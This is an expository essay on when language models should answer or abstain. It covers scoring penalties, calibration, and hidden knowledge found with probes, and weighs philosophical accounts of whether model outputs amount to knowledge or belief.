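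"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating the threshold in the prompt. The model would be told to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50 percent, 3 for 75 percent and 9 for 90 percent. (The preprint misprints the second as 2.) If the threshold is unstated, a model that often declines and one that rarely does can each be right for different users. OpenAI ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but that order fits any threshold between 0 and 1. Overstating how much weight an elevator can carry does more harm than inventing the meaning of an acronym, so the right threshold can vary with the question.

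The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), calls a question with stated scoring an "open rubric". In its experiment, the prompt offered partial credit for declining, which has the same effect as penalizing wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns nothing, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75 percent.

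Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without a safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines if it judges that its answers disagree. When the prompt didn't mention scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With open rubrics, where the prompt states the penalty for a wrong answer, the safeguard improved the score at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. At a penalty of 0, where declining can't help, the model picked the better of its two answers instead.

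Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75 percent of the answers a model gave were right, even though the prompt set 75 percent as the target.

The experiment supports the practical proposal more than the explanation that right-or-wrong marking made current models guess. It shows that the scoring rule can change which method looks better, but it varied only prompts and scores. To test that explanation, someone would have to train similar models under different scoring rules and compare them.

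### What models do when they may decline

SimpleQA and a newer benchmark, AA-Omniscience, both count abstentions separately from errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The model gets no search tools and is instructed to answer only if it is confident. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a wrong answer lowers the score as much as a right one raises it.

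That puts the threshold at 50 percent, except when an answer could be partially correct. AA-Omniscience has this fourth grade for answers that are accurate but not detailed enough, such as 25 when the exact figure is 24.8. Partially correct answers score zero, like abstentions, so answering raises the expected score whenever a right answer is more likely than a wrong one. If an answer has a 42 percent chance of being right, a 20 percent chance of being partially correct and a 38 percent chance of being wrong, giving it raises the expected score even though it will probably not be fully right.

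The table compares two pairs of models. The SimpleQA results are from 2024. The AA-Omniscience results are from October 2026 and come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' results page for a version of the benchmark without the questions that had become too easy. The page gives net scores and either accuracy or error rates, and the other AA-Omniscience figures are calculated from those.

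| Model and benchmark | Right | Wrong | Neither | F-score | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 38% | 61% | 1% | 38% | −23 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SimpleQA | 29% | 36% | 35% | 35% | −7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, AA-Omniscience | 68% | 22% | 10% | about 72% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, AA-Omniscience | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | about 72% | 54 |

In both pairs, one model gets more questions right and the other has the better net score. GPT-4o also has a higher F-score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the two newer models have nearly equal F-scores. Fable would score higher than Carbon if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half a point, and Carbon would score higher with any larger penalty. With a penalty of 3, Fable would score about 2 and Carbon about 45. These figures assume the models would answer the same questions whatever the penalty, which is unlikely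 if the prompt states it.

The top net score has risen a lot since launch in November 2025, when Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero then, so a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. By August 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5 at 43, with 65 percent accuracy. The October version left out easy questions, so the higher scores at the top of its ranking don't come from an easier test.

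Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, the share of a model's responses that are wrong once its correct answers are excluded. Among the leaders, Carbon's rate is 11 percent and that of a related model, Gemini 4 Argon, is 4 percent, while Fable 5.1's works out to nearly 70 percent. A low rate alone proves little, because a model that never answers has a rate of zero. In August, the model with the lowest rate, 1 percent, was MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters and is tiny by current standards.

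These figures don't show which model knows more, because Carbon left more than a third of the questions without a full answer and might have got some of them right if it had guessed. An accuracy score depends on both what a model could answer and how readily it answers. An instruction to answer only if "confident" doesn't specify whether 50 percent or 90 percent is confident enough, so how readily a model answers still depends partly on the model.

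### Calibration

A threshold of 75 percent is useful only if answers with a probability of 75 percent are right about 75 percent of the time. This agreement between probabilities and results is called calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days when she forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain.

Suppose a model gives 100 of its answers a probability of 0.80, but only 60 of them are right. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3, the model's probabilities imply an average of 0.80 − 0.20 × 3 = 0.20 points per answer. The actual average is 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60 points. The rule for when to answer is correct, but the model loses points by applying it to inflated probabilities.

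Good calibration isn't enough either, because a useful probability also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.42 on every question and is right on 42 percent of them, it is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities can't separate the questions it should answer from the ones it should decline.

Pre-training tends to produce calibrated token probabilities. It penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. If the model regularly gives its favoured continuations too much probability, scaling those probabilities down reduces the average penalty, so training pushes the model to do so. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The pre-trained model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, but the match was clearly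 worse after reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward the outputs they prefer.

But later training doesn't necessarily destroy the information. Wei and colleagues asked several models each SimpleQA question 100 times at a temperature of 1, took the most frequent answer and compared its frequency with its accuracy. More frequent answers were more often right for every model they tested. For o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024 with extensive further training, frequency roughly matched accuracy. For such a model, a top-ranked answer that appears in 42 of 100 samples has about a 42 percent chance of being right, at least on questions like these.

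Stated confidence did worse. When the same models were asked for a best guess and a percentage, their answers tended to be more accurate at higher percentages, but they consistently overstated their chances of being right. If a model relies on the same inflated estimate when told to answer only above 75 percent confidence, it could give many answers that are right much less often than that. The negative scores of the four newer models in the 2026 experiment fit that explanation, although the models could also have ignored the target.

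Whether a model counts as calibrated also depends on what counts as one answer. Wei and colleagues grouped samples only if the text matched. Suppose that 35 of 100 samples are "NYC", 25 are "New York" and the rest name various other cities. The most common text makes up 35 percent of the samples, but the two names for New York together make up 60 percent. If the model is right about 60 percent of the time in such cases, it is well calibrated when samples are grouped by meaning but looks underconfident when they are grouped by text. With a penalty of 1, it should give this answer, but a program that matched only texts would make it decline. The argument from pre-training doesn't settle whether models are calibrated over meanings, because the training penalty depends on the exact text.

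In *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024), Mahaut, Aina and colleagues compared five ways to estimate confidence on eight open models from the Falcon and Mistral families. For questions, they trained a probe on a model's internal states to predict whether its greedy answer would be right. They also measured the probability the model assigned to the text, asked the model how confident it was, measured the probability of "Yes" when they asked whether it knew the answer, and checked whether ten sampled answers agreed.

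The trained probes were the most reliable. For models trained to follow instructions, stated confidence and agreement between samples were reasonable alternatives. The comparison measured how well each method separated right from wrong, so a score of 0.75 may not mean a 75 percent chance of being right. The estimates also often changed when the researchers paraphrased or translated a question or statement. A model might therefore answer one wording and decline another, even though it should be equally likely to know the fact in both cases.

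### When "unsure" competes with the answers

Prompts often allow a model to reply "unsure" without stating any penalty. The word is then one more candidate for the next token. Suppose a model asked for Australia's capital gives "unsure" 0.35, "Canberra" 0.30, "Sydney" 0.15 and everything else 0.20. Greedy decoding outputs "unsure", although Canberra is the most probable city. If "unsure" had only 0.25 and the other 0.10 were spread across unrelated words, the model would answer "Canberra" with the same 0.30.

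So greedy decoding has no fixed threshold here. It outputs an answer if the answer is more probable than "unsure", and the probability of "unsure" can depend on the instructions and on how often the word appears in the prompt's examples. The comparison doesn't account for how bad an error would be.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, tested how many right answers are lost when a model may reply "unsure". They asked models questions from several databases with that reply allowed, then repeated the decoding with it blocked. For questions about the most popular subjects in the database DBpedia, blocking it roughly doubled the accuracy of Llama3-70B, from 11.2 to 23.0 percent. The effect was often smaller. Llama3-8B rose from 9.8 to 13.6 percent on the same questions, and Llama2-70B stayed at 25.2 percent on questions about popular films.

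These gains matter if the aim is to find out what a model has stored, but they don't show that "unsure" was the wrong reply. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, blocking "unsure" helps Llama3-70B only if it adds fewer than 11.8 wrong answers per 100 questions. For Llama3-8B, more than half of the original replies on DBpedia were "unsure", blank or otherwise uninformative. If blocking "unsure" turned even half of all replies into answers, a gain of 3.8 points would mean only about 8 percent of the new answers were right. They would be worth giving only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about 0.08 points.

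The same trade-off appeared in the 2026 experiment with newer models. Making a model decline when its two answers disagreed lowered accuracy because some of the withheld answers were right. Any rule that stops a model from giving weak guesses will also block some right answers, unless the model's confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Worth saying and worth believing

When a model may decline, its choice to answer depends on the penalty for a wrong answer as well as on its credence, so that choice alone doesn't show whether it believes the answer. Suppose a quiz contestant has a credence of 0.80 that Canberra is the capital of Australia. If wrong answers carry no penalty, she says "Canberra". If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine and passing scores zero, the threshold for answering rises to 0.90, so she passes even though her credence is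 still 0.80.

She learned nothing about Australia from the announcement, so her credence is still 0.80. Afterwards she could naturally say, "I thought it was Canberra, but it wasn't worth the risk." If she believed only what was worth saying, the host could change her beliefs about geography by changing the rules of the quiz. Giving an answer doesn't show belief either when wrong answers carry no penalty. It would then make sense for her to guess a stranger's birthday with a credence of 1/365, but hardly anyone would say that she believed her guess.

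Some philosophers hold that practical stakes affect what a person knows, a view called pragmatic encroachment. Someone may know that the bank is open on Saturday when little depends on it, but not know it on the same evidence when she would lose her house if she were wrong. On a similar view of belief, the contestant might stop believing that the capital is Canberra. But the required credence would then rise and fall with the stakes, so this view does not support a fixed threshold of 50 percent.

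A language model may decline to answer even when it has a belief. Kalai and colleagues found that models declined more often when the prompt set a higher target, although the questions were otherwise the same. It is simpler to suppose that the scoring rule changed the models' decisions and left their confidence roughly the same than that one added sentence removed many of their beliefs about history and science. Smolin and Wilder's results support this explanation for capable models, since one number predicted their decisions at several different thresholds.

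Researchers could measure a model's confidence by varying the target it is given for answering. If it answers "Canberra" when the target is 50 percent but declines when it is 75 percent, its confidence should lie between the two. This works only if the model follows the stated target. Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the target, and they propose testing for this by comparing accuracy and error rates across targets. The test doesn't require a list of every wording of an answer. The four models they tested in 2026 would fail at 75 and 90 percent, because too many of their answers were wrong. An answer from one of those models at a stated target of 75 percent may therefore have less than a 75 percent chance of being right.

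## Is ranking the right answer first necessary or sufficient for knowing it?

Ranking the right answer first may be neither necessary nor sufficient for knowing it. A model might store a fact without ranking the right answer first, or rank that answer first for reasons that have little to do with the fact. Similarly, a quiz contestant who passes on a question may still know the answer, and one who names the right city may have guessed.

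### Knowing without confidence

In 1966 the philosopher Colin Radford described Jean, a French Canadian who says he knows no English history. When a friend quizzes him, Jean hesitates and feels that he is guessing, but he gets several answers right, including 1603 as the year Queen Elizabeth I died. He concludes that he must have known some English history. Radford agrees that Jean knew the date, but thinks he never believed it. If Radford is right, knowledge does not require belief, contrary to the traditional analysis.

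One could reply that Jean doesn't know the date, because he couldn't give any reason for preferring 1603 to 1613. Another possible reply is that he believes it without realising. The philosopher David Armstrong instead argued that the case is too unclear to test a definition, and that philosophers should first build a theory from clearer cases. Radford answered that the case might be clear to people who hadn't learned the traditional analysis from a narrow range of examples.

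Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, tested this with passers-by on the University of Wisconsin-Madison campus. In their version, Kate has studied hard for a history exam and recited the date of Elizabeth's death to a friend a few hours earlier. As she reaches the question about it, the teacher announces that one minute is left. Kate panics, can't remember the date, decides she has to guess and writes "1603".

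Each participant read one story and answered one question, either whether the character knew the fact or whether she believed it. Thirty people answered each version. The other four stories also described people whose behaviour or feelings don't fit what they have learned:

| Story | Said the character knows | Said the character believes |
|---|---|---|
| Kate guesses the right date under pressure | 87% | 37% |
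| A driver forgets about a bridge closure he read about | 67% | 50% |
| A professor has seen proof that athletes do as well as other students, but treats them as less able | 63% | 23% |
| After a horror film, a woman panics when her friend turns on a tap | 83% | 30% |
| A husband explains away clear signs of his wife's affair | 87% | 67% |
| All five | 77% | 41% |

No participant answered both questions about Kate. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the people in them would say that she knows the date and doesn't believe it, since 87 minus 37 is 50. The groups were small, and the difference was statistically significant for only three of the stories (Kate, the professor and the horror film). Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel conclude only that philosophers can't dismiss knowledge without belief as obviously absurd. *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)* (2013) reports four more studies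 and likewise concludes that philosophers shouldn't treat it as the default view that knowledge requires belief.

In a blog post also titled *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, they draw on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing, a capacity to get things right, and believing, a tendency to act and think in certain ways. Someone can have a capacity she rarely exercises, so on this view Kate can be able to produce the date without tending to rely on it.

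Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, accept that Kate knows the date but argue that she also believes it. They separate occurrent belief, a thought that someone consciously endorses, from dispositional belief, information that is available for her to endorse. A sleeping adult, for example, still believes that 7 + 5 = 12. Kate has no occurrent belief about Elizabeth's death, but the date is in her memory and presumably guides her pen. Her panic temporarily keeps her from recalling it, much as careful packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking. When Rose and Schaffer reran the experiments with questions that made the dispositional sense clear, people's answers again fitted the view that knowledge requires belief.

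This reply explains the survey results well, since every detail that suggests Kate has no belief concerns how she feels. It also makes belief much easier to have, because if a stored memory is enough, a person can believe something while sincerely saying she has no idea.

If Kate knows the date, then knowledge doesn't require confidence above 50 percent, contrary to the majority criterion, because her conscious credence in 1603 is presumably well below one half. Her case fits the top-rank criterion, since 1603 is her best guess. On Holguín's view, she may even believe it for that reason.

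We can test whether ranking first is necessary by changing the story. Suppose Kate panics and writes 1558, the year Elizabeth became queen, then remembers 1603 on the way home. The date was in her memory throughout the exam but didn't guide her answer, so only one of Rose and Schaffer's two reasons for calling it a belief still applies. Some people would say she knew the date but couldn't think of it, while others would say she didn't know it for those few minutes.

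### Right answers that a model never gives

Some language models are in a similar position to the Kate who writes 1558. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for hidden knowledge, meaning knowledge that researchers can read from a model's internal states but not from its output probabilities. They measure knowledge of a fact by pairing every right answer with every wrong one:

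K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs

The scores can come from the model's outputs or its internal states. In the original Canberra distribution, Canberra is more probable than both Sydney and Melbourne, so K is 1. If Canberra and Sydney swapped probabilities, Canberra would rank above only Melbourne and K would be 1/2, but the model would get no credit under the top-rank criterion.

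K can even be higher for a model whose top answer is wrong than for one whose top answer is right. Suppose a question has two right wordings and three wrong answers, which makes six pairs. A model that ranks one right wording first and the other last gets three pairs right. A model that ranks a wrong answer first and the two right wordings next gets four. The researchers therefore also report how often K is exactly 1, which they call full knowledge. This is stricter than the top-rank criterion, because every right wording has to outrank every wrong answer. Neither measure sets a minimum probability or takes the size of the lead into account.

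The main experiment used three open models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and about 1,700 questions per model. The questions asked whom someone had married, who wrote a book, which company made a product or which label represented a musician. For each question, each model gave one greedy answer and 1,000 answers sampled at a temperature of 1. The answer in the key was missing from these for 64 percent of questions, so the researchers added it. Another model marked the answers, and its marks agreed with the researchers' more than 99 percent of the time.

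The researchers then scored every answer on the list in several ways. They calculated its output probability, with and without an adjustment for length, and asked the model whether the answer was correct. They also trained a probe on the model's internal states to estimate the chance that an answer was right. One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, which is a bus, although BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma's scores were:

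| Answer | Correct? | Output probability | Probability of "correct" when asked | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

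"BMW" ranks first by output probability, with a large majority, so both criteria pick a wrong answer. When asked about each answer separately, Gemma gave two right answers and two wrong ones more than 90 percent each, so a 50 percent threshold would accept all four. The probe ranks both right answers highest, although its top score is below one half. "Volvo Buses" never appeared in the 1,000 samples.

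The probe ranked answers better than any output method did, for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, its K was 40 percent higher than the best output method's (0.70 rather than 0.50, for example). The gap was 57 percent for Gemma, 48 percent for Mistral and only 14 percent for Llama. In a smaller test with Qwen3-32B, which has about four times as many parameters, the gap was 12.5 percent. The best output method was always to ask the model whether an answer was correct, so models were better at recognising right answers than at producing them.

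On 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On 9 percent, the model never generated the right answer, but the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one once the researchers added it. Under stricter conditions, including an output probability below 1 percent, the share was 7.2 percent. On facts like these, the model would nearly always fail even the lenient test that accepts one right answer in fifty samples.

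Chance could explain some of these cases. If there are four wrong candidates, as in the Volvo example, a random ranking puts the added answer first one time in five. With hundreds of wrong candidates, chance is a very poor explanation. The 9 percent is therefore more convincing for questions on which the model proposed many different answers.

The probe also often ranked a wrong answer first. Choosing the answer it scored highest raised average accuracy from 21.2 percent under greedy decoding to only 23.7 percent. When the researchers made sure that the right answer was on the list, accuracy reached 32.0 percent, so the probe's first choice was still wrong on about two thirds of the questions.

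### What the model knows, or what a probe can learn from it

If a probe learned the facts from its own training examples, its accuracy would reveal nothing about the language model. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on 2,000 questions that shared no subjects or answers with the test. They also trained similar classifiers on only the words of the questions and answers. Those classifiers distinguished right answers from wrong ones with 49 to 51 percent accuracy, which is chance level, while a probe with access to the model's internal states reached 64 percent. The information about the test facts must therefore have come from the language model.

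It doesn't follow that the model knows those facts. Suppose an examiner attaches a pulse monitor to the Kate who wrote 1558 and reads out a list of years. If her pulse jumps at 1603, the examiner can learn the date from her pulse. The jump is good evidence that she has a trace of the date in memory, but she can't yet use that trace to answer the question. If she heard "1603" and said "Yes, that's it", most people would be more willing to say that she knew.

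Asking a model whether an answer is correct is closer to that second test, because the model makes the judgement and the researchers don't have to train anything. Asking worked better than output probability for every model, which is some evidence of knowledge that doesn't show up when the model has to produce an answer. But in the Volvo example, Gemma gave "Volvo Buses" and the wrong answer "BMW Group" the same score, 0.980.

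Herrmann and Levinstein hold that a representation counts as a belief only if the model uses it, and the hidden facts fall short of this condition. When a model never gives the right answer, whatever the probe detects evidently has too little effect on the answers. The experiment did not test whether the information affects anything else the model does. The researchers who ran it also didn't check related facts, though they suggest that knowing that Paris is the capital of France may require knowing that Paris is in France.

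"Never" also applies only to a narrow situation. Each question had one wording, and the prompt told the model to return only the answer, so it couldn't reason first. If a hint, another wording or a few sentences of reasoning would get the model to answer "Volvo Buses", it is like someone with a word on the tip of her tongue, a comparison the paper makes. If nothing would, "knowledge" seems too generous a word for what the probe found.

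Gekhman and colleagues suggest that later training might cause the gap by concentrating probability on one answer or by favouring fluent answers over accurate ones, but they didn't test either explanation. Their results are strong evidence that a model's first choice doesn't show everything it stores, but weaker evidence that a model can know a fact it ranks low, because that depends on whether the model can ever use the fact.

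To train the probe, the researchers needed questions to which the model knew the answer. They assumed that it probably did whenever its greedy answer was correct. So the study assumes that ranking first is usually sufficient for knowledge, while casting doubt on whether it is necessary.

### Names, defaults and lucky wordings

Someone who has never heard of the writer Astrid Lindgren could guess from her name that she was born in Sweden. A model can do the same, and its answer would look just like one it had remembered. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, looked for such answers among 1,209 facts from CounterFact. Earlier researchers had counted these facts as known to GPT-2 XL because it completed them correctly. The study found 510 for which the model had probably used a shortcut, and 365 about subjects so obscure that it had probably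 never memorised the fact. The two groups may overlap, so between 42 and 72 percent of the "known" facts are doubtful.

They looked for three shortcuts. The answer may share words with the question, as in the Volvo example. A person's name may suggest a country, so that a model predicts Kye Ji-Su is a South Korean citizen. The wording of the prompt may favour a common answer, such as "London" after "was born in", whoever the sentence is about.

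The researchers then built a new dataset, PRISM, for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. It separates four kinds of prediction:

| Kind | How the researchers identify it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | The continuation isn't a fact |
| Guesswork | The answer is of the right type, such as a city, but isn't consistent across paraphrases |
| Shortcut | The answer is consistent, but the subject is an invented person |
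| Exact recall | The answer is correct and consistent, the subject is well known and none of the three shortcuts explains it |

An answer counts as consistent if it is among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases. The researchers call such answers "confident", even though the answers don't have to rank first or have a probability above 50 percent.

The invented people in PRISM show that a model can answer consistently without knowing the fact. PRISM contains more than 8,000 consistent predictions about them for each model. Nobody can know where a nonexistent person was born, so these predictions must come from something other than memory. For example, a model that relies on a Swedish-sounding name will give the same answer however the question is paraphrased, because the name stays the same. The same problem affects the HighlyKnown grade, which requires a correct greedy answer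 under ten different prompts.

Paraphrases are better at exposing right answers that depend on a particular wording. Fierro and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg". A researcher who tried only the first prompt would give the model full credit and miss that the right answer depends partly on the phrasing.

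Saynova and colleagues also found differences inside the models. In causal tracing, researchers corrupt a model's internal representation of the subject, restore one part of it at a time and measure how much of the answer's original probability returns. For exact recall, this recovery peaked in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. The other kinds of prediction had no such peak. In a separate test, they stopped the final position, where GPT-2 XL makes its prediction, from using information from the subject. This lowered the answer's probability by up to about 80 percent for exact recall, 40 percent for guesswork and 7 percent for ordinary text.

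Using the results of causal tracing, a small classifier sorted predictions into the four kinds with 72 to 78 percent accuracy, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. So researchers can partly tell how a model arrived at an answer, even when they can't tell from the answer itself. But the evidence comes from old models, and the researchers warn that their filters miss some shortcuts. Their results also changed when they analyzed high- and low-probability answers separately, so some of the differences may reflect how probable the answers were.

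A shortcut can still be a good reason to believe something, since most people with Swedish-sounding names probably come from Sweden. But the writer Tove Jansson, who has such a name, was born in Helsinki. Someone who goes only by names would conclude that both Lindgren and Jansson come from Sweden, and would be right only about Lindgren. Her evidence would be merely statistical, like the odds in a lottery, and many philosophers don't accept such evidence as grounds for belief.

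### Five definitions and a platypus

Whether a correct first choice amounts to knowledge also depends on the definition of knowledge. Fierro and colleagues translated five definitions from epistemology into conditions for a language model, and asked philosophers and computer scientists how far they agreed with each:

| A model knows a fact if | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| the fact is true, and the model believes it and everything that follows from it, without contradiction | 49% disagree | 52% agree |
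| the fact is true, and the model believes it and has a justification | 47% agree, 34% disagree | 57% agree |
| the fact is in the model's store of knowledge, which has no further definition | 84% disagree | 57% disagree |
| the fact is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at the truth | 62% agree | 57% agree |
| the model believes the fact, and this leads to correct predictions about relevant matters | 60% disagree | 31% agree, 36% disagree |

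Fierro and colleagues say a model believes a claim if it gives the claim high confidence. They explain in a note that the confidence must be high relative to the other values the claim could have, not simply a high output probability. Canberra's 0.42 therefore has to be compared with Sydney's 0.31. This test is closer to the top-rank criterion than to a fixed line at 50 percent, but they don't specify how large the lead must be, so it is unclear whether 11 percentage points would be enough.

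They illustrate the definitions by asking Llama-3-8B whether platypuses are mammals. It answers yes and adds that they have fur, but it also answers that mammals don't lay eggs and that platypuses do, which implies that platypuses aren't mammals. So it doesn't know that platypuses are mammals by the definition in the first row. It does by the definition in the last row, because the belief that mammals don't lay eggs leads to correct predictions nearly all the time. It also has a justification, since it can explain step by step which features of mammals platypuses have. The same first choice, "yes", counts as knowledge under two of these definitions but not under the one in the first row.

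The consistency requirement is very strict. Many biologists who know about the platypus would still say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning that mammals in general don't. Nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs, since that would include every theorem that follows from the axioms of arithmetic. A requirement limited to closely related facts is more realistic, and researchers already test such facts after editing a model. After an edit that changes Lionel Messi's football team, for example, the model should also name the new team's league.

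The justification requirement is easier to meet, perhaps too easy. Fierro and colleagues accept as justification a correct chain of reasoning or a link to training text that states the fact. But a model can choose an answer because of someone's name and still produce a convincing explanation for it, so an explanation would have to be the real reason for the answer to count. Checking whether it is takes the kind of internal evidence that Saynova and colleagues collected.

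The survey had 105 respondents, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, so the percentages are rough. The wording may also have affected the results. The statement about true belief left out the requirement to believe what follows from one's beliefs, which may have made philosophers less likely to agree with it. Some respondents may have taken the word "useful" in another statement too literally.

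Still, the two most popular definitions of knowledge require justification or an aim at the truth, and neither ranking first nor exceeding 50 percent measures these. Fierro and colleagues mention a suggestion from earlier research that a high probability might count as justification if the model is well calibrated. Otherwise, an answer that meets either criterion can satisfy at most the belief condition.

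In 2024, 11 percent of the philosophers said that language models know things, and 54 percent said that they don't. Among the computer scientists, 34 percent said yes and 31 percent said no. More people in each group, 24 percent of the philosophers and 55 percent of the computer scientists, thought that language models could know things in theory. These opinions predate today's models, but much of the disagreement was about what knowledge requires, which more capable models won't settle.

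### Would a higher threshold exclude luck?

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* explains that, on the traditional analysis, a true belief without good support may be no better than a lucky guess. A higher probability threshold excludes many lucky guesses, because a well-calibrated model is usually wrong when it gives an answer a probability of 0.20 and seldom wrong at 0.95.

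But someone can be confident on bad grounds. Fierro and colleagues retell a well-known case in which John looks into a field, mistakes a dog for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep there. He has a reason for his belief, but it is true only by luck, because a real sheep is standing out of sight. John could be 99 percent sure, so no threshold short of certainty would exclude his belief.

In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o become less confident when their evidence is unreliable. They gave the models questions with supporting texts, some of which explained the answer properly while others reached the right answer through a guess or a vague memory. When they measured confidence by token probability or by repeated sampling, the guesses and vague memories raised it slightly, much as the proper explanations did. A threshold on those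 probabilities would therefore do little to separate well-supported answers from poorly supported ones.

The confidence that the models stated in words followed a somewhat different pattern. On a set of science questions, GPT-3.5 stated an average confidence of 0.85 without any text, 0.94 with a proper explanation and 0.84 with a lucky one. Its accuracy rose from 67 percent without any text to about 85 percent with either kind. Following the lucky text was sensible, since it contained the right answer. But because accuracy was about the same whether or not the text was reliable, it can't show whether the model had good grounds for its answer.

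Shortcuts are an even clearer problem for a threshold. Suppose 95 of every 100 people with Swedish-sounding names were born in Sweden, and a model that has learned only this gives "Sweden" a probability of 0.95 for each of them. The model is perfectly calibrated, and all 100 answers pass a threshold of 0.90, but five are wrong. The probabilities don't show which five, since Lindgren, who was born in Sweden, gets the same 0.95 as Jansson, who was not. Raising the threshold to 0.96 would reject all 100 answers, and it would also reject any answer that another model had remembered with a probability of 0.95.

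A higher threshold would also exclude some of the best candidates for knowledge, including Kate and a model that has stored a fact but splits its probability between the right answer and a plausible wrong one.

Researchers can test whether a model has more than a shortcut by including people for whom the shortcut fails. If a model ranks Sweden first for Lindgren and Finland first for Jansson, it can't be relying on how their names sound. Finland might have a probability of only 0.42, with Sweden close behind because of the name. Ranking Finland first would still be better evidence of a stored fact than giving Sweden a probability of 0.95 for Lindgren, because the shortcut favors Sweden for both.
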